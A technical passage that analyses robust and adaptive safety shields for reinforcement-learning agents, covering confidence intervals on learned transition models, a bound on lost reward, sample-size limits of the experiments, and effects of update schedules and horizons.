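Suppose the fatal action earns 10 points in room A and 2 in room B, and the safe actions earn nothing. The best safe policy takes the fatal action only in room A and averages 5 points. Under the equal-margin rule, the best average is 3. If the probability of entering room A is unknown and its interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, an agent that chooses its own budgets can give room A a budget of at most 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

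| How the budgets are set | Known probabilities | Interval from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses | 5.00 | 4.55 |
| Equal margins | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The shield's design causes a loss of 2 points that would remain even with unlimited data. The interval's width causes a loss of at most 0.45 points, which disappears as the data grow. The width causes no loss for the equal-margin rule here, because both rooms have the same budget and it doesn't matter which one the opponent favours.

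Measuring the two losses in a real task requires three numbers: the reward of the best safe policy, the reward with a shield that knows the probabilities, and the reward with the learned shield. The experiments compare only the last two. The difference between them is the reward lost because of the intervals, if both shields set their budgets in the same way.

### What an unknown graph costs

Each transition in the learned model has a Clopper-Pearson interval with an equal share of the confidence budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test two versions. When the graph is known, only the possible transitions get shares. When it is unknown, every combination of state, action and next state gets one, which makes |S|² × |A| shares for |S| states and |A| actions.

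Splitting the confidence budget into more shares when the transition graph is unknown requires relatively few extra samples. One test environment is a grid of 225 cells with five actions (four moves and staying put). The chosen action happens 90% of the time, and each of the other four happens 2.5% of the time. The known graph has at most 5,625 transitions, and the unknown graph has 253,125 possible ones. With a confidence budget of 0.05, not knowing the graph raises the number of failure-free tries needed to show that a hazard has a probability below 1% from about 1,226 to 1,605, or by 31%.

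Ruling out missing transitions can take many more samples. The method uses the test described earlier, in which the lower bounds of the intervals for the next states seen so far must add up to more than 1 − p_min, where p_min is a known minimum probability for every transition.

In an open cell of the grid, p_min can be at most 0.025, so the five lower ends must add up to more than 0.975. Each lower end lies below the true probability, and the five gaps add up. If the observed frequencies match the true ones, the test needs about 35,000 tries of each action. After 20,000 tries, the most used in the experiments, the lower ends add up to only about 0.967. The runs reported for this grid therefore probably used a more lenient form of the test.

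The same intervals can also rule out transitions without using any more of the confidence budget, because every combination already has its own share, including those that never occurred. After enough tries without a particular next state, the upper end of its interval falls below p_min. The transition then can't exist, because its probability must be either zero or at least p_min. In the grid this takes about 637 tries. Ashok and colleagues use almost the same condition to decide that no transition leads out of a set of states, which would take about 610 tries here.

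The two tests take the same number of tries when an action has only one outcome. The difference grows with the number of successors, because the sum test needs an accurate estimate for every real successor, while the other test only has to rule out nonexistent ones. An action that needs 1,605 tries to pass a 1% limit will already have passed the test that needs fewer tries.

### A bound on the lost reward

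The safety guarantee holds at every sample size, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. How much reward the shield costs is a separate question, which the paper's Theorem 4 addresses. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss compared with the best truly safe policy is at most

2B × [ ε + ηH / (κ + ηH) ]

The quantities in the formula are:

- η, the model error, is the largest distance between the true distribution of any state-action pair and any distribution in its learned set. The distance is half the L1 distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
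- H is the longest expected time, under any fixed rule for choosing actions, until a run either violates the specification or reaches a region where it no longer can.
- κ is the safety slack. Some policy must have a worst-case probability of violation at least κ below the limit p.
- ε comes from stopping value iteration early, and more computation makes it as small as desired.

The proof starts from the best truly safe policy, which the shield may reject because it looks unsafe in the worst case. At each step, the opponent's choice leads to a different next state than the true distribution would with a probability of at most η. Over the whole run, this can raise the probability of a violation by at most ηH. The proof compensates by mixing in the cautious policy that has the slack κ. At the start of each run, the agent flips a biased coin and follows the cautious policy for the whole run with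 probability r. To bring the mixture back within the limit, r has to satisfy

r × κ = (1 − r) × ηH

which gives r = ηH / (κ + ηH). The mixture is safe under every model in the learned set, so the shield allows it. It differs from the best policy in a fraction r of runs, and each of those can cost at most 2B.

The next table uses a slack of 0.05, an expected time of 20 steps and ε = 0. The sample sizes are for a pair with two equally likely successors and the reference share of 0.000005, assuming the observed frequency equals the true probability.

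| Model error η | Samples of the pair | Share of runs with the cautious policy, r | Bound on the lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 B |
| 0.001 | 5.2 million | 0.29 | 0.57 B |
| 0.0001 | 520 million | 0.04 | 0.08 B |

If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than B, so a bound of 1.60 B is uninformative. The bound becomes informative only when ηH is smaller than κ. In this example, η must be below 0.0025, which takes over 830,000 samples. In an open cell of the grid, 20,000 samples give an η of about 0.014 and, with the same slack and time, a bound of about 1.7 B. The theorem therefore shows that the loss goes to zero with enough data, but it gives no useful limit on the loss at the sample sizes in the experiments.

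The problem gets worse when the expected time H is unknown. The paper gives a formula that is always safe to use in its place, N / qᴺ, where N is the number of states multiplied by the number of memory states needed to track the specification, and q is the smallest transition probability the learned model allows. With N = 10 and q = 0.1, the result is 100 billion steps. For the grid, it has more than 700 digits.

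A second version of the theorem avoids H by discounting later rewards. It compares the models only over the first T steps, after which the agent switches to the safest policy, and it uses whichever T gives the best bound. With a discount of 1% per step, η = 0.0001 and κ = 0.05, the best T is about 240. The bound is then about 41% of the range of possible returns, even if the learned risks are exactly right. With η = 0.01, the bound is over 99% of that range.

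Both versions use a single η for the whole model, so the worst-estimated pair determines the bound. Suppose 999 pairs have ten million samples each, and one pair that no good policy visits has 100. That pair gives an η of about 0.23, so r is about 0.99, even though the shield may not reduce the agent's return. Giving the important pairs a larger share of the confidence budget or more samples would not improve the bound.

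The proof allows a tighter bound, because at each step it needs only the error of the pair the agent is using. Taking the maximum over all pairs is a simplification. Summing the errors along the best policy's expected route would give a bound that the corner does not affect. Each pair's error is weighted by its expected number of visits, and these weights are also a natural choice for deciding which intervals should get larger shares of the confidence budget.

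### Six test environments

The experiments use three environments, each in two versions. The table gives the size of the shield's model and the highest violation probability the specification allows.

| Environment | States | Limit | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 50% | using the fast refill more than 50 times in 100 steps |
| Media streaming, alternative | 2,222 | 50% | a danger level above 20 |
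| Colour bomb grid | 225 | 50% | entering a bomb cell |
| Colour bomb grid, timed | 4,950 | 1% | after a bomb, failing to reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for two |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 5% | meeting the ghost |
| Pac-Man, slippery | 4,624 | 50% | meeting the ghost |

In the streaming tasks, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty by choosing between a slow and a fast refill. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, which affect only the reward. If it tracked them, the 28 free cells would allow up to 2²⁸ coin patterns for each combination of agent and ghost positions.

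Four of the six limits are 50%, far looser than the 0.1% to 5% that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in 2025 with known probabilities. A learned shield can meet a loose limit more easily, because its intervals can be wide before the worst-case risk of the starting state exceeds the limit. The results therefore give little evidence of how much data strict limits need, except in the timed grid and ordinary Pac-Man.

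Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare four shields: one that knows the true probabilities, one that treats the observed frequencies as true, and the two robust shields, one given the graph and one not. Each pair gets between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator, and the intervals together hold with 95% confidence. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, then trains an agent under each shield.

With too few samples, the robust shields sometimes could not start, because no budget satisfies the conditions when the worst-case risk of the starting state is above the limit. This happened in slippery Pac-Man even though its limit was 50%. The worst-case risk is high because the intervals are wide. In the colour bomb grid, for example, after ten tries without hitting a particular bomb, the upper end of the interval for the probability of hitting it is still 0.71, even with a known graph.

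Once enough data were available, the robust shields met the required safety level in every environment. At small sample sizes they stayed well above it, so the agents left much of their violation budget unused and earned lower rewards. As the sample size grew, the rewards rose towards those of the shield given the true probabilities. The shield built on observed frequencies often broke the safety limit, for instance in Pac-Man. The paper plots all these results as curves and gives no table of values.

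### What the environments can and can't show

The effect of wide intervals is easier to see in some environments than in others. In the first streaming task, a violation depends only on how often the agent chooses the fast refill, which the agent fully controls. The unknown probabilities affect the buffer, which does not affect safety. With a known graph and equal margins, the width of the intervals therefore does not change what the shield allows, and even with ten samples per pair the shield should match the one that knows the probabilities.

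The alternative streaming task is a better test because the danger level rises and falls at random. The slow refill lowers it half the time and raises it 40% of the time, while the fast refill raises it 80% of the time. These probabilities are the same at every time step and, apart from the ends of the scale, at every danger level, but the method estimates them separately for all 2,222 combinations of danger level and time. At 20,000 samples per pair, it uses 89 million samples to learn two distributions. If a designer pooled the data, as in the tied models described earlier, the smallest experiment, with ten samples per pair, would have about 20,000 samples for each distribution, the same as the largest experiment without pooling.

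This task also falls outside the conditions of Theorem 4, which requires the states in the shield's model to determine the full history. The model leaves out the buffer, and packets leave the buffer at random, so the states don't show how full it is. The agent therefore has to give the same budget to every next state with the same danger level and time. It can't set aside more for runs in which the buffer runs low, when a fast refill is worth the most. Pac-Man meets the requirement because the agent's path shows which coins it has collected. The safety guarantee doesn't need the requirement, so it still applies to the streaming task.

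### What 15 evaluation episodes can show

The paper estimates the probability of meeting the specification from 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds, or 45 episodes per point on a curve. This is adequate for a 50% limit, because a policy that met the specification in exactly half of all runs would do so in 29 or more of 45 episodes less than 4% of the time. A result well above 50% is therefore good evidence that the policy meets the limit.

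Forty-five episodes are too few to show that an agent meets the stricter limits. Even if none of them contains a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation is 6.4%. At the same confidence level, showing that the probability is below Pac-Man's limit of 5% takes 59 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below the timed grid's limit of 1% takes 299. An agent that violated the timed grid's specification in 5% of episodes would still have a 10% chance of completing 45 episodes without a violation.

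Small samples can also make a safe agent look unsafe. A Pac-Man agent that meets the ghost in 4% of episodes is within its limit, but it has about a 27% chance of meeting the ghost three or more times in 45 episodes, which would put its point below the 95% line. One point below the line is therefore weak evidence against the shield built on observed frequencies, but its repeated failures across sample sizes and environments are much stronger evidence.

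Three seeds aren't enough to test the 95% confidence level either. That level is how often the sampled data lead to a model whose intervals all contain the true values, so testing it requires many separate datasets. If each seed drew its own dataset and 30% of datasets gave an unsafe shield, all three shields would still be safe 34% of the time. The support for the 95% figure comes from the proof, and the experiments mainly show how the reward changes as the data grow.

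## An adaptive shield that learns the model while the agent acts

The experiments in *Robust Shielding* used a simulator to draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair. Often there is no simulator, and the agent can only learn how dangerous a route is by taking it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore rebuild the shield repeatedly during training from the data the agent has collected so far. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) had already used a similar loop for partly unknown environments. Brorholt and colleagues assume a known graph, so their method only has to learn the probabilities.

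### The training loop

The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of every state-action pair and updates its estimates after each step. The program also counts each transition that occurs. After every 1,000 episodes (complete runs), it re-estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts, computes the risk of each action over the next 100 steps and builds a new shield.

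The shield allows actions with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it uses the fallback rule of the offline shield it builds on, with a margin κ of 0.01. On 95% of steps, the agent takes the best action that the shield allows. On the other 5%, it picks at random from all the actions, including those the shield blocks.

The first shield is built without data, so in many states the fallback rule allows nearly every action. The agent therefore has more freedom in the first 1,000 episodes than the word "pessimistic" suggests. After the first update, the actions' estimated risks differ, and the shield starts to block some actions. In three of the five test environments, the reward dropped sharply at that point and recovered as the agent adapted.

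### Three ways to estimate a probability

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators, including Hoeffding intervals that divide a confidence budget of 0.1 equally and a smoothed point estimate with no interval.

Their default is the linearly updating interval, which Suilen and colleagues introduced for learning MDPs. It starts from a prior interval for each transition and treats that interval as if it came from a small number of earlier samples, called its strength. Here the strength is 10 when the data agree with the prior interval and 5 when they conflict with it. If the prior interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and k of n tries led to a successor, the updated interval runs from about

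k / (n + 10) to (k + 10) / (n + 10)

A conflict arises when the observed frequency of some successor lies outside its current interval. The update then uses the lower strength, which gives the data more weight, so the interval can move, or even widen, to correct an earlier mistake. Suilen and colleagues also cap the strength so that old data count for less. When they swapped the transition probabilities of a test environment partway through learning, their method was the only one that found the best policy both before and after the change.

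The next table compares the estimators for an action that either fails or succeeds, with Clopper-Pearson for reference. The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson rows use the reference share of 0.000005. The point estimate adds nine imaginary observations for each successor.

| Estimator | Highest failure probability after 10 failures in 1,000 tries | Failure-free tries to pass a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
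| Linearly updating interval | 0.020 | 95 |
| Point estimate | 0.019 | 162 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.033 | 252 |
| Hoeffding | 0.090 | 2,580 |

The linearly updating interval uses no confidence budget, so it is as narrow in a model with a million transitions as in one with ten, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the interval is about 0.01 wide, and the observed frequency typically differs from the true probability of 0.5 by more than that, so the interval contains 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

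The dangerous error for a shield is an interval whose upper end lies below the true failure probability. When the true probability is 5%, this happens in about 8% of samples of 1,000 tries and in a third of samples of 10,000. The errors become more frequent because the interval shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of tries, while the scatter of the data shrinks only as 1/√n. They also become smaller, because the estimates still converge to the true probabilities. The interval therefore mostly misjudges actions whose risk is close to the threshold.

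The Hoeffding version has two problems of its own. The usual inequality assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so its coverage does not automatically hold when earlier outcomes decide which actions the agent samples next, a problem that confidence sequences address. The printed formula for the half-width also lacks its square root:

η = ln(2 / share) / (2n)

Without the root, 1,000 tries and the reference share give a half-width of 0.006 instead of 0.080. An interval that narrow would miss the true probability of a fair coin about two-thirds of the time. The corrected version of the paper by Suilen and colleagues includes the root. In the experiments, the Hoeffding shield needed more data than the others, as expected from the correct formula, but smoothing would also slow it down, so the results don't show which formula the program used.

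### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues repeated every configuration 100 times. They measured the final policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and computed its exact risk (the probability of an unsafe episode) from the true model. The table gives the averages for the default shield, which uses linearly updating intervals and worst-case risks.

| Environment | States | Main danger | Reward | Final risk |
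|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | coming too close to a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | slipping towards a predator that sits between start and goal | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | slipping into one of several holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | slipping off the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | drifting into a gravity well while visiting checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

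The gravity environment shows most clearly what an imprecise model costs, because later checkpoints are both more valuable and closer to danger.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Reward | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle (true probabilities) | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Linearly updating, pessimistic | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Hoeffding, pessimistic | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The unshielded agent crashed in nearly every episode, even though its training reward included a strong penalty for crashing. The default shield reduced the risk to about the oracle's level, but the agent earned less than half the oracle's reward. With the Hoeffding shield, the agent never crashed, but its total reward was negative. That is roughly the score of an agent that gives up on the checkpoints, since each step subtracts a little reward and the agent can leave early through an exit.

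The Hoeffding shield wasn't worse everywhere. In the antlion environment it earned 6.33 with a risk of 2.8%, and in the aircraft environment 15.54 with a risk of 8.2%, better than the default on both measures. The effect of wide intervals on reward varies because they also change which route the agent learns first.

### Why Hoeffding intervals stayed too wide

Before the first update, the pessimistic shields and the point-estimate shield mostly used the fallback rule. After one or two updates, most shields used the 5% threshold most of the time, except in the aircraft environment. The pessimistic Hoeffding shield sometimes never reached the point of using it most of the time.

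A rough count for the aircraft shows why. At 20 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes contain 200,000 steps, or about 120 per state if spread evenly. With Hoeffding's inequality, an action that never led to a collision still needs 2,580 tries to pass. Even the linearly updating interval needs 95 tries per action, and the second aircraft's random movements spread the data over many situations. In the environments with fixed obstacles, the agent passes the same few places in every episode and soon has enough data there.

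The shield does not need precise estimates for most transitions. The average error over the whole model fell most at the first update and barely changed afterwards, although the estimates along the agent's usual route kept improving. Brorholt and colleagues regard this as desirable, because the agent would have to keep visiting a dangerous area to learn its exact transition probabilities.

### How blocking an action stops the data

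The same selectivity can block a good action for the rest of training. Suppose an action has a true risk of 2%, within the 5% limit, and the agent has tried it 50 times with one failure when the shield is rebuilt. The upper end of its linearly updating interval is 11/60, or about 0.18, so the shield blocks it. If failures continued at 2%, the action would need about 317 tries in total before the shield allowed it. But the agent now takes other actions, so the interval doesn't narrow and the next shield blocks the action again.

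If the agent explores only within the shield, it never gets another sample of an action the shield blocks. Longer training then doesn't narrow the action's interval, even if the action is safe and a few hundred tries would prove it. An offline shield has wide intervals where the policy that collected the data avoided an action, but an adaptive shield can cause the shortage of data itself.

### Exploring outside the shield

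This is why Brorholt and colleagues let the agent's random actions ignore the shield. In the example, if the state has four actions, the agent tries the blocked one on 5% × 1/4 = 1.25% of its visits, so the missing 267 tries take about 21,000 visits. An agent that visits the state once per episode would make only about 110 of those tries in the remaining 9,000 episodes, and the action would still be blocked at the end. With Hoeffding's inequality, the agent would need about 7,200 tries, or more than half a million visits.

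Unshielded exploration therefore helps most with actions that are already close to passing, or in states that the agent visits many times per episode. In some of the experimental environments, it did not significantly change reward because the first route the shield allowed was already good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed routes that were more promising.

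The drawback is that the shield no longer limits the risk of every action during training. Suppose the agent passes a ledge once per episode, and one of its four actions there causes a fall 30% of the time. Random exploration then causes about 37 falls in 10,000 episodes, even if the shield knows every probability exactly. In most environments, the total number of violations during training was still about the same as with the oracle shield, so the blocked actions were evidently not very dangerous on average. Brorholt and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform choice with one that favours states and actions with little data. The agent would then less often try actions that the data already show to be dangerous.

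### Reading the intervals optimistically

An optimistic shield can also break the loop. It uses the lowest risk that the intervals permit, so it allows an action until the data show that the action is dangerous. The interval for the action with one failure in 50 tries has a lower end of 1/60, about 0.017, so the shield allows the action.

With this shield, wide intervals lead to accidents instead of lost reward. If an action fails 10% of the time, the lower end of a linearly updating interval rises above 5% after little more than ten tries. A Hoeffding interval takes 2,580 tries, or about 258 failures. The update schedule adds to the problem, because an agent that takes the action once per episode could take it 1,000 times, and fail about 100 times, before the first update. The penalty in the reward might steer the agent away before the shield does.

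The loss is smaller in the final policies than in this example. In the antlion environment, one of the optimistic shields earned 6.66 with a risk of 6.0%, while the default shield earned 5.27 with a risk of 4.5%. Optimistic shields also lose the safety guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the requirement during training, but they haven't yet tested this.

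### Why the pessimistic shield was riskier in the aircraft task

A less cautious shield can also produce a safer policy. In the aircraft environment, both pessimistic shields ended with a risk of just over 8%. One of the three less cautious shields (the point estimate and the two optimistic ones) reached 5.2%, with a slightly lower reward of 14.17.

The cause is the fallback rule, which the aircraft shield used most of the time. As in the offline Pac-Man maze, the rule tends to favour the actions with the most samples, and here those are the actions on the route the agent learned first. Suppose the agent has taken one manoeuvre 2,000 times with 200 failures, and another 50 times with one failure.

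| Manoeuvre | Observed risk | Pessimistic reading | Optimistic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Unfamiliar | 2% | 0.183 | 0.017 |

In the worst case, both manoeuvres exceed the 5% threshold. The fallback rule allows only the familiar one, because the other's worst-case risk is more than 0.01 higher. The pessimistic shield thus forces the agent to use the manoeuvre that fails five times as often, and each repetition further narrows that manoeuvre's interval. The optimistic shield blocks the familiar manoeuvre, which the data show to be too risky, and allows the other.

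Ranking actions by observed risk would pick the unfamiliar manoeuvre in this example, but it could also pick an action that looks safe only because its few tries happened to go well.

### When to rebuild the shield

The timing of the updates affects how much the agent learns before the restrictions begin. The table gives the reward, with the final risk in brackets, for different numbers of episodes between updates.

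| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Updating the shield more often gave worse results in the antlion and gravity environments, even though the shield used fresher data. A likely reason is that the first update comes earlier, when the agent has tried few routes, and the new shield then keeps it on those routes. In the aircraft environment, the final risk fell from 12.9% with updates every 250 episodes to 7.0% with updates every 2,000, while the reward hardly changed. In the sinkholes environment, more frequent updates gave a higher reward, so no single delay between updates suits every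 task.

In the gravity environment, the adaptive shield earned 11.02 with 1,500 episodes between updates, at a lower risk than the default. At least some of the 11.6-point gap between the default and the oracle therefore comes from the update schedule, not from the width of the intervals at the end of training.

### How far ahead the shield looks

The shield's horizon matters even more. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield let it take the more rewarding road, which earned 9.57 and ended in a violation 40.1% of the time. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road. A 5% threshold does little to limit the risk over the whole episode if the danger lies beyond the horizon.

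In the gravity environment, the choice is more gradual:

| Horizon (steps) | Reward | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A longer horizon covers more of the real danger, but it also gives the imaginary opponent more steps to exploit the width of the intervals. The shield with a 50-step horizon almost matched the oracle's reward of 19.86, but with about three times the oracle's risk.
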